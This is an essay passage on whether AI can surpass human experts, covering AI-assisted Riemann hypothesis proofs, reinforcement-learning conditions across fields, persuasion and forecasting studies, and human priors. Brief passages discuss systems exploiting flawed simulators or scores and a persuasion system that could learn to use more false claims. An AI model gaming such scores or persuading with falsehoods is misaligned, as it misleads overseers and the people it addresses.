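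Only 127 of the solved problems came with formal proof code. For the other 245, specialists had to check the proofs by reading the papers, many of which run to more than 100 pages. OpenAI published its agents' internal reasoning for ten problems. It had given the agents 4,000 problems and claimed success on about 9% of them, but it did not say which ones they had failed to solve, so mathematicians can't tell whether the failures have something in common, such as needing a new theory.

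The release followed a protest by mathematicians. In September, after OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, 28 Fields medallists warned in an open letter that AI companies were using open problems as benchmarks. They feared this would close lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have signed the letter.

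### Old ideas in a new combination

One of the October results, a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, has been studied closely enough to show where its ideas came from. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input, equals zero only at inputs whose real part is 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts of these zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1.

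The positions of the zeros limit how irregularly the primes are distributed. If no zero has a real part above *θ*, the standard estimate of the number of primes up to *X* is wrong by at most about *X* to the power *θ*, ignoring smaller factors. OpenAI's main proof gives *θ* = 7/8. For *X* = 10²⁴, this limits the error to about 10²¹, whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10¹². Before this proof, nobody had ruled out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1.

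Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof introduced no new concepts, though mathematicians had long expected to need one. Alexander Dunn and the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł had developed some of the techniques that the model used. Dunn calls the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Radziwiłł thinks that most consequences of the Riemann hypothesis already follow from this weaker version.

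This resembles the case described earlier of a model combining facts that no single person has put together, but here the people who knew the techniques best had not seen the connection. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) followed within the month and builds on both the main proof and an alternative proof that OpenAI had published, which gives a weaker bound of 11/12.

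### Did the proof of the Riemann hypothesis contain a new idea?

On November 20, 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, which he had developed with an internal version of Claude over about six weeks. Experts had been far more cautious in their forecasts. In August, after Claude produced a lesser result about the zeta function's zeros, the Fields medallist James Maynard saw "no pathway" from those methods to the hypothesis, according to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*. In October Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, suggested that people working with AI might make progress by 2050, according to Superinteressante's *Matemático da Anthropic prova Hipótese de Riemann, maior problema da matemática* (2026). Maynard may still have been right about the August methods, since the November proof used a different approach.

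It began with an old argument. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov gave a new proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials play the part of whole numbers. In simplified form, one constructs a polynomial that is zero at each of the *N* points to be counted. If its first *m* − 1 derivatives are also zero at those points, each point counts as *m* zeros. A polynomial of degree *D* can't have more than *D* zeros, counted in this way, so

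*N* ≤ *D*/*m*

A polynomial of degree 1,000 with *m* = 10 therefore limits the number of points to 100. The number *m* is called the multiplicity. A high multiplicity makes the limit useful, but a whole number has no derivative, so there was no obvious way to get multiplicity in the original problem.

Alpöge writes that he chose the general direction, combining two ideas from a simpler problem, and found a suitable setting for it. He had recognised Stepanov's argument, without the multiplicity, in one of OpenAI's published results. Claude then proposed replacing the missing multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates some of the multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to *X*, the chain has about √*X* lifts, so a sum up to a million would need about 1,000. Alpöge considers this length the suggestion most likely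 to astonish other mathematicians.

His account needs some caution because he works for Anthropic, which went public that week, and he admits he has not mastered parts of the mathematics. His descriptions of those parts paraphrase a summary Claude wrote, and he warns that they might make no sense. The proof does not depend on his account, because he published it as 17 million lines of Lean.

Lean's developers and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library, confirmed the proof the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they exported the proof in a form that could not carry malicious code, then ran it through several independent checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that different programmers have written versions of the kernel in different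 languages, so the versions are unlikely to share a bug.

Whether the proof contains a new idea is less clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components. The tools it lists for the hardest part, such as theta lifts and Galois representations, were already known. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who wrote that the code contains essentially all the number theory of the past 50 years.

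Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found familiar ideas in the quasi-Riemann proof, but at first glance thought the November proof used "completely different ingredients". Maynard thought it was too early to tell how much was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, which quotes both men, notes that many researchers had expected a proof to require a new theory.

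Shorter versions of the proof have begun to make its main idea clear. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the proof to 76,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo explained the central argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. The argument constructs mathematical objects that are divisible by very large numbers but limited in size. This is useful because it can force a value to be zero. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and lies between −1,000 and 1,000 must be zero. On December 2, Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account for human readers, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

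The principle is old, but using a chain of about √*X* theta lifts to apply it to the primes appears to be new. In mathematics, using a known tool in a way no specialist had considered can ordinarily count as a new idea, even if it isn't a new theory. Persistence clearly helps, though it doesn't explain the proof by itself. In the August project, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 copies of itself check its approaches, while the staff offered little more than encouragement.

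Whether the idea counts as a theory matters less to the question of human ability. People had tried to prove the hypothesis for 167 years before a specialist and Claude proved it together. The pair therefore surpassed every previous mathematician on this problem, but the proof doesn't show that Claude would have succeeded alone. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do by itself, because they involved much less human guidance. Gowers has also reported two occasions when GPT-5.6 Pro solved, on its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. As with Co-Scientist, these results don't show what imitation alone could achieve.

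### What people still supply

Lean can confirm that code proves a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly expresses the famous problem. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* raised this point before the proof had been confirmed. To address it, the checkers compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had already written and reviewed. If that statement had been wrong, every kernel could have accepted a proof of something else.

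The proof also builds directly on Mathlib's other definitions and theorems, which volunteers spent years writing. Future systems could write more of this kind of library, but someone would still need to confirm that each definition captures the intended concept. On November 29, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the proof. The extension has a related weakness because it takes three results from the literature as axioms, and reviewers still have to check that the Lean versions match the published theorems.

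In some projects, people supply the strategy as well. *An asymptotic Jensen-Polya criterion for GRH* (2026) describes the division of labour behind a smaller result related to the Riemann hypothesis. The human author chose the goal, which extended his own earlier work, and planned the proof. Axiom's system, AxiomProver, did the detailed calculations, chose the parameters and wrote the Lean code. OpenAI's simple prompts show that a human plan isn't always necessary, but people still selected the 4,000 problems.

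Selection matters because a checker doesn't distinguish trivial theorems from important ones. AlphaGeometry generated about 100 million theorems, which its developers used for training and didn't expect mathematicians to read. Nobody has yet built a verifier for importance. Mathematicians judge it by whether a result explains others or opens new questions, which may take years to become clear. The first judgements on the Riemann proof are mixed. Maynard said he was "super excited" about the solution but found AI's part in it "slightly unsatisfying". International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award Alpöge its $1 million prize, because it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.

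## Which strategically important fields let AI learn past human level?

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. The proof checker Lean can check each step of a proof, a wrong proof harms nobody, and the AI can try again immediately. Few other fields that matter to companies, armies and governments have all these advantages, and AI's results in them are more uneven.

### What learning by trial requires

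Reinforcement learning can take a system past human level only if the scores it learns from reflect real success, not just a person's opinion of it. The system also needs many attempts, so each one has to be quick and use few resources. It must be able to fail safely, either in a simulator that behaves like the real world or in a real setting where mistakes do little damage. Some of its early attempts also have to succeed, or it has nothing to reinforce.

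If a system makes *n* attempts a day and each succeeds with probability *p*, it averages *n* × *p* successes a day. With 1,000 attempts a day and a success rate of one in 1,000, it averages one success a day to learn from. If the success rate is one in a million, it averages one success every 1,000 days, or nearly three years.

Human examples can raise *p* at the start. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes a program that follows an expert at first, then relies more on its own trials once it estimates that it can do better. At best, it scored 130% more than a standard reinforcement-learning program without an expert. Imitation alone would have kept it near the level of a weak expert, and reinforcement learning alone can take millions of trials.

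### The cost of slow trials

AlphaGo Zero's first training run used about 4.9 million games in three days, or about 19 a second. The table shows how long the same number of trials would take if each one were slower.

| Length of one trial | One at a time | 1,000 at a time | 25,000 at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 57 days | 1.4 hours | 3 minutes |
| 1 hour | 560 years | 204 days | 8 days |
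| 1 day | 13,400 years | 13 years | 6 months |
| 1 month | 408,000 years | 408 years | 16 years |

The last column matches AlphaGo Zero's rounds of 25,000 games. Building more laboratories would not shorten the time much, because each round of trials depends on what the system learned from the previous one.

Other tasks may need far fewer trials than Go, which AlphaGo Zero had to learn from scratch. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) reports that a small language model improved at forecasting after a single pass through about 2,100 questions. The model could already read, search and reason, so it had much less to learn than AlphaGo Zero.

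### Applying the conditions

The entries below are rough judgements, and each field contains easier and harder tasks.

| Field | Can anyone check results without relying on opinion? | Time per trial | Safe practice? | Do early attempts succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Partly, with tests | Seconds to hours | Yes | Often |
| AI research | Benchmark scores, but not the value of an idea | Hours to weeks | Mostly | On small projects |
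| Cyber security | Yes, on practice networks | Minutes to days | If the network is isolated | Often |
| Chip design | Yes, but final proof requires manufacture | Hours to months | Yes | Yes |
| Biology and materials | Yes, by experiment | Days to years | Partly | Sometimes |
| Drone racing and air combat | Yes | Seconds to minutes | In simulators | Rarely at first |
| Robotics | Usually | Seconds to minutes | Partly | Rarely on delicate tasks |
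| Persuasion | Partly, by what people do afterwards | Minutes to months | Ethically difficult | Often |
| Forecasting | Yes, after the event | Days to years, or minutes with past events | Yes | Often |
| Military and political strategy | Rarely | Months to decades | Only in war games | Unclear |

### Software, AI research and cyber security

Software comes close to meeting all the conditions, but the best human engineers may still have an advantage on larger jobs. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) compares an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 with people at building AI agents for business tasks, such as banking and compliance. Two people attempted each task in about four hours and could use an AI coding assistant running the same model. The agent scored below the better of the two on most tasks, and on three tasks it did no better than either. Because the participants could use the same model, the comparison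 measures what a person can add to it, not whether it could beat an unaided engineer. Two participants per task are too few to represent the best engineers.

In AI research, a program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, but not whether a research question was worth asking. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reviews tests of models from 2024 and 2025. Agents outperformed human experts when both had little time, but did worse when both had a lot. Reviewers rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than researchers' ideas. But when experts carried out both sets of ideas, the reviewers preferred the projects based on the researchers' ideas.

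In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), newer agents running Opus 4.8 did all the engineering for two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who posed the questions rejected both results. These tests don't show AI beating the best researchers on whole projects, though AI companies have released stronger models since.

Even a numerical score can be too noisy to guide improvement. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes a system that searches for better research agents and compares them with one designed by people. The human-designed agent outscored six others on 18 machine-learning tasks, but the gaps between the leading agents were small compared with the random variation between runs. A search that relies on such scores can easily select an agent that scored higher only by chance.

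Success is easier to measure in cyber security, because a practice network can record whether an attacker reached a protected file or a defender closed a weakness. In 2025 the company XBOW reported that its automated system had reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a site where people report security flaws to companies for payment. The system used language models that had learned from human text and code. The ranking depends on the number of accepted reports as well as their severity, which favours a system that can examine many targets at once. The result shows that AI could beat the leading human participants on that measure, but not that it could find flaws the best specialists would miss.

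### Chips, biology and materials

Chip designers can test a layout in software before manufacture. In 2021 Google researchers reported that a system trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, at least as well as human engineers. It learned from its own layouts instead of copying engineers. Fully evaluating every layout would have taken too long, so the training used a quick estimate based mainly on wire length and crowding. Other researchers disputed whether the system outperformed experts and existing software. AlphaEvolve later simplified a circuit for one of Google's chips, a narrower task whose results can be checked more exactly.

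In biology, a system can sometimes learn from slow experiments that scientists have already done. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted new structures far more accurately than the other research groups in CASP, an international contest. The correct answers in its training data came from physical measurements, so scientists' ability to predict structures did not limit what the model could learn.

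Most questions in biology and materials science have no such archive. Robots can speed up the experiments, but there must also be a reliable way to interpret the results. In 2023 the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of them was new, partly because the automated analysis had misread X-ray measurements. Broader research is even harder. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that on NatureBench, a set of tasks drawn from papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, agents matched the published results in only a minority of cases.

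### Drone racing and air combat

Drone racing has produced one of the clearest wins over top humans outside board games. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede et al., 2026) describes a drone that beat three human world champions in succession to win a knockout competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025. Its fastest time for two laps through 11 gates was 16.56 seconds, while every human time listed for the knockout races was 19 seconds or more. None of the three champions recorded a time in their heat against the drone, and the drone did not record one in the final either, so the results are better evidence of its speed than of its reliability.

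A small neural network controls the drone's motors 500 times a second. It learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, without copying human flights. *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, in Live Science, quotes Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, as saying this took "millions of tries". The simulator could run very fast because it modelled only the physics of flight and not the camera images.

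No simulator matches a real drone exactly, so the researchers varied properties such as motor strength during training, often by 40% or 50%. The network had to learn to fly many versions of the drone, and the real one was similar enough to those for the skill to carry over. Lap times in the simulator closely matched real ones, but crash rates did not, because some real crashes happened when the drone misjudged its position from camera images, and the simulator did not include that error.

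Earlier systems had already beaten professional pilots in halls with equipment that tracked the drone's position. *On Your Own* (2025) reports that another drone beat professionals in a hall with tracking equipment and was competitive with a champion in a hall without it. MonoRace's win matters more because independent organisers ran the contest and allowed no outside tracking.

In 2020, a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated air combat. It had learned mainly by reinforcement learning, and it received the opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. In 2023, an AI flew a real aircraft against a human-piloted F-16, but the US military didn't publish who won. The simulated result shows superhuman control in one kind of duel, but it doesn't show that the program could plan a mission.

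### Robots that people cannot operate well

Robots often learn by imitating a person who operates them remotely. Some movements are so delicate that operators rarely succeed, which leaves the robot with almost no good examples. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) addresses this with a system called GLIDE. A coding agent reads a description of the task, predicts what could go wrong, and writes a program that adjusts the operator's commands before they reach the robot. When two robot arms carry a plate, for instance, the program keeps them at the same height. After every ten attempts, the agent studies the recordings and revises the program.

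| Successful demonstrations out of 10 | Operator alone | With rules written by an expert | With GLIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a plate of small tomatoes | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Passing a marker between hands and standing it upright | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Pouring from a wine bottle into a glass | 0 | 6 | 9 |

The researchers then trained a robot to imitate the collected attempts, including some failures. On the three tasks, the robot succeeded in 7, 6 and 6 out of 10 attempts when GLIDE's program was still adjusting its commands, and in 0, 4 and 4 without the program. The samples are small, and Song and colleagues reported the best of three versions of the program for each task, which probably makes the demonstration figures slightly too high.

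The robot outperformed people who operated it remotely without help, but did worse than an ordinary person using their hands. Human demonstrations were still necessary because the operator decided what to do, and the program only constrained how it was done. The result shows that knowing what counts as a mistake can make up for a lack of good examples.

### Persuasion

A conversation lasts minutes, and researchers can measure whether it changed someone's stated opinion or led them to give money. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used both measures. The researchers, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, then rated it again. The table gives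 the change in agreement compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

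The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. By Cunningham's strong standard, the AI was superhuman compared with this group, but the experiments did not include experienced politicians, negotiators or salespeople.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true. So the AI surpassed people by making more arguments, not by finding ones that people couldn't.

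In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised donations by about 21p, more than three times the 7p that professional canvassers added. Five to ten months after the first three experiments, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues used general-purpose models with instructions on how to persuade, so the experiments show that a model can beat expert persuaders without practising on the test. However, the models had learned from a great deal of human text.

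### Forecasting

Developers can eventually check a forecast against the outcome, but they may have to wait months. They can speed up training by using past questions, as long as the model hasn't had access to the answers. They can also rerun a model on the same question with different instructions, which they can't do with a person who remembers what happened.

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The best system, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms. The institute called the results parity, not superiority, and noted that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions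 in 2024.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the outcome, objects to this comparison. In *Not So Fast*, the company points out that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and updated their predictions little, although discussion and updating normally improve forecasts. It also suspects some systems of copying the market prices they receive. In an earlier analysis, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, out of a maximum of 1.

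Further analysis supports part of this objection. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench's results up to August 11 and found that no forecaster had reliably beaten the market price it was given, after accounting for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median had not either. Similarly, the system described in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) matched superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than the market on a harder set of questions.

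Live contests avoid the outdated human baseline. *FutureEval spring results* reports that professional forecasters still beat the bots in a tournament that the forecasting site Metaculus ran from January to April 2026. But Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, beating every human in an open field of hundreds. Other AIs came second and fifth. A single season's result could be luck, and the winners used language models trained on human text and read human journalism to make their forecasts.

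### Military and political strategy

A government that wants advice on sanctions needs to know what would happen with and without them, but it can observe only one outcome. That outcome may take years to appear and depend on many things besides the decision. Leaders can't repeat a war thousands of times, and a war game depends on its designers' assumptions about how people behave. The board game Diplomacy has exact rules and a clear score, but its best programs needed human data to predict human players.

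Success at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to such decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, describes conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Its experts expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still worse than top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast might not identify a cause, because the conditions that lead voters to choose a party could also affect the market.

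None of this evidence shows AI beating the best human strategists at real decisions. A fair test would also be hard to design, because people disagree about who the best strategists are and how much of their success was luck.

### When simulators and scores mislead

A system that searches for high scores will also find cases in which the score is wrong. Suppose a simulator's score for a design is its true quality plus an unrelated error, and both follow bell curves. For a design that scores *s* points above average, the expected real improvement is

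*s* × *V*(quality) / (*V*(quality) + *V*(error))

where *V* is the variance, a measure of how widely something varies. If quality and error vary equally, a design that looks ten points better than average will really be about five points better. If the error's variance is nine times as large, the expected improvement is only one point.

The calculation assumes that errors are random. A fixed flaw in the simulator is more dangerous because training can teach the system to exploit it. More practice in the same simulator would then raise its score without improving its real-world performance, just as a faulty verifier can repeatedly reward the same wrong answer.

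Testing a forecasting system on past events can overstate its skill, because the system may find an article published after the event, or its model may have learned the outcome in training. Metaculus therefore doesn't accept such tests as conclusive evidence that bots match superforecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In persuasion, a system rewarded for changing opinions could learn to persuade better by making more false claims, since study participants were largely unable to detect them.

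### Can partial feedback be enough?

Imperfect scores can still be useful. In the bell-curve example, even the poor simulator gives a positive expected improvement, so a company could use it to pick the most promising designs and test only those in reality. MonoRace did this by running millions of trials in a simulator, then using far fewer real flights to find out which networks crashed too often.

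A system can also recover useful information from poor demonstrations. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a program on simulated movement tasks using demonstrators who acted optimally only 5–15% of the time. The program estimated which actions were good by comparing the demonstrators and asking an expert a few questions, then practised using those estimates as its reward. It performed about as well as methods trained only on the optimal actions. However, these simulated tasks had one shared standard of success, which political advisers often lack.

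Skills learned in checkable fields may also transfer to other fields. Zhao and colleagues' models became better at mathematics after practising only on code, but both fields reward exact reasoning and have definite answers. The weaker results on conditional forecasts suggest transfer can be incomplete even between closely related tasks. To measure transfer to strategy, researchers would need to train a model only on checkable tasks and compare its advice with that of experts on decisions whose outcomes are still unknown.

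An organisation could gain a strategic advantage before anyone had such evidence. Planning a campaign, for instance, includes predicting events, writing software and persuading people, and each of these tasks gives some measurable feedback. If AI did these tasks better than the best specialists, people could make the final decisions themselves and still outperform rivals who relied on human work alone. But they would have to judge how the parts of the plan fit together, and a persuasive system could make a weak plan look stronger than it was.

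## Does starting from human culture limit a model or help it go further?

When results take years to appear, people rely on methods they have inherited. Bitter cassava, a root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon make it safe over several days by scraping, grating and washing the root, boiling the liquid, and leaving the rest to stand before baking it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste, but someone who skipped the other steps could poison their family over many years. One person could not easily discover the whole method by trial and error, because the harm appears too late to show which step was missing.

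The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this example to explain cumulative culture, an idea he helped develop with Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. People learn what earlier generations worked out, improve it a little and pass it on, until they have methods that nobody could have invented alone. But faithful copying also preserves useless steps, since a person who doesn't know why a method works can't tell which parts matter. A language model inherits both the useful methods and the useless steps from human text.

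### Large models as cultural technologies

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with writing, print and markets. A market price condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a model similarly condenses an enormous body of text. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly learning from thousands of earlier applicants.

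On this view, discovery requires abilities that the models lack, such as acting on the world, revising explanations as evidence accumulates and setting new goals. Cultural technologies spread what people with these abilities have found, but "without innovation, there would be no point to imitation". Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate in situations common in their training data and least accurate in new ones.

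They also accept that models might find patterns across human knowledge that no individual could see. They accept that an artificial system could in principle innovate as people do, but in March 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from doing so. Farrell and Shalizi restated the view in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), calling it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

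The proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis partly fits this account, because it combined techniques specialists already knew. But it also established something nobody had known, so recombining known techniques can itself be discovery. The account fits models trained only on text better than models trained with a proof checker. Farrell and colleagues say that large models have no conception of truth and falsity, but a checker tests for truth during training, at least in mathematics.

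### The Bitter Lesson

By contrast, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into a system helps at first, then stops helping and can hold back progress. He reasons that computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually outperform those that rely on built-in human knowledge. He names search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit with more computing power.

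Sutton wants agents "that can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". The chess program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods had outperformed programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract since the 1970s.

Language models contain much of what people have discovered, but they learned it by a general method that improves with computing power, and no programmer gave them rules of grammar. Sutton's examples mostly concern knowledge that researchers designed into programs. A hand-written rule stays until a programmer removes it, whereas reinforcement learning can weaken a habit learned from data if the habit leads to low scores. The history he describes is therefore only indirect evidence about training on human data,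 though he and Silver later extended the criticism to human data as well.

### How a human prior helps and hinders

A human prior is the set of probabilities a system assigns to possible actions after learning from people. It helps mainly by making early successes more common, which gives reinforcement learning something to improve.

Suppose a task takes ten steps, each with 30 options, only one of which is right. A system choosing at random completes the task about once in 590 trillion attempts. If a human prior gives the right option a 50% probability at every step, the system succeeds once in 1,024 attempts.

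Now suppose some steps require an option that people almost never choose, and the prior gives it a probability of one in 10,000.

| Steps that need an unfamiliar option | Average attempts per success with the human prior | Average attempts per success at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 590 trillion |
| 1 | 5.1 million | 590 trillion |
| 3 | 128 trillion | 590 trillion |
| 4 | 640,000 trillion | 590 trillion |

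With one unfamiliar step, the prior still helps enormously. Practice on related tasks could make the system almost certain to get the nine familiar steps right, and it would then succeed about once in 10,000 attempts. With four unfamiliar steps, random choice would be better, but neither method would be practical. A prior is therefore most useful for solutions that differ from human practice in only a few places.

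Starting from human data can also hold a system back when a familiar method works fairly well. Suppose the familiar method wins 60% of games, and an unfamiliar one would win 90% after practice but wins only 20% at first. Reinforcement learning will make the unfamiliar method rarer before the system has learned to use it. A system that starts from random play can also get stuck on the first good method it finds, but human data makes a system more likely to settle on a method that people already use.

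Human experts have this problem too. Research on chess masters has found that a familiar solution can prevent them from adopting a better one.

DeepMind's comparison of AlphaGo Master with AlphaGo Zero can't separate the two effects, because the programs differed in more than their use of human games. A better experiment would also vary how far the best solution is from human practice. In Go, researchers could delete every game containing a certain strong opening, train systems on the remaining games and see whether self-play rediscovers the opening. They would repeat this with different penalties for departing from human play, amounts of exploration and training budgets, and include a system trained without human data.

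All the systems should eventually reach the same level if human games only save time. But if the games also narrow the search, the systems with the strongest penalties should remain weaker, especially when the deleted opening is important.

### Programs that learn over generations

Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran a related experiment with programs in place of people in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*. Each new program was trained by reinforcement learning and could watch the best program of the previous generation. It received no reward for copying, and it saw the older program less and less often, so it had to learn to act alone. They compared the last generation with a single program that had as much experience as all the generations combined.

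In one task, programs learned a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each wrong guess. After one round of passing on skill, they already outscored a single program that had trained for as long as five generations. Training over generations also worked better on a navigation task and on planning a short route through several cities.

The single program did worse on the digit task because it settled too early on what it had learned first. A new program started without those habits but could still learn by watching the old one. Resetting the last two layers of a single program's network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best. So part of the benefit of culture in this experiment came from learners not inheriting everything.

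In a second version, the programs learned by updating a temporary memory while their weights stayed fixed. The researchers had first trained them alongside a demonstrator that knew the answers but made mistakes at a rate the researchers set. On the digit task, programs trained with a very accurate demonstrator later accumulated less skill, apparently because they had come to rely on it too much. Programs trained with a very unreliable one had not learned to make use of others. The navigation task required a more accurate but still imperfect demonstrator, probably because following another program around was harder to learn.

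The experiment shows that demonstrations can both help and hinder learning, but the tasks were very simple. The demonstrators' errors were also unlike many human errors, which whole communities share and pass on. The researchers' software always selected the best program for the next generation to watch, but people can't always tell whom to copy.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Human culture can also absorb discoveries made by machines. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They covered the first 60 moves of each game, and used KataGo to estimate the chance of winning after the player's move and after KataGo's own choice. They defined the quality of a move as

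100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the score is 97.

The average quality of play changed comparatively little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, then rose sharply. The researchers also found the first move in each game that made its sequence of moves different from every earlier game in the records. This move had tended to come later as the records grew, but after 2016 it started to come earlier.

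These novel moves improved in quality more than other moves did. The table shows the differences Shin and colleagues estimated, controlling for the player and the move number. Zero is the quality of other moves played before superhuman AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before AlphaGo, moves that departed from known play reduced a player's chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points compared with other moves. After AlphaGo, the reduction was only about 0.1 points.

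Players could have achieved some of this improvement by memorising computer moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memory would help less. Move quality also rose among the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in replies to opponents who had just played a move KataGo would not have chosen. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games had diverged from every recorded sequence by move 21. When the researchers added 600,000 computer moves to the records from before AlphaGo, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

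These checks are good evidence that players learned more than a list of moves. But the study had no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, and Shin and colleagues do not claim to have proved that novelty caused the improvement. The study also used KataGo to score moves, so moves in KataGo's style may have scored slightly too well. Still, the size and timing of the change suggest that Go players, relying on their shared knowledge, had left good moves unexplored for decades.

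### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested more directly whether people can learn from a system that began without human games. They searched AlphaZero's network for patterns of activity that corresponded to plans in chess. They kept those that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that helped another AI program choose better moves. They then selected positions to illustrate each one.

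Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, first tried to solve a set of these positions. They then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same positions and attempted new ones based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Each player had 12 or 16 positions per stage, so the published percentages correspond to these numbers:

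| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

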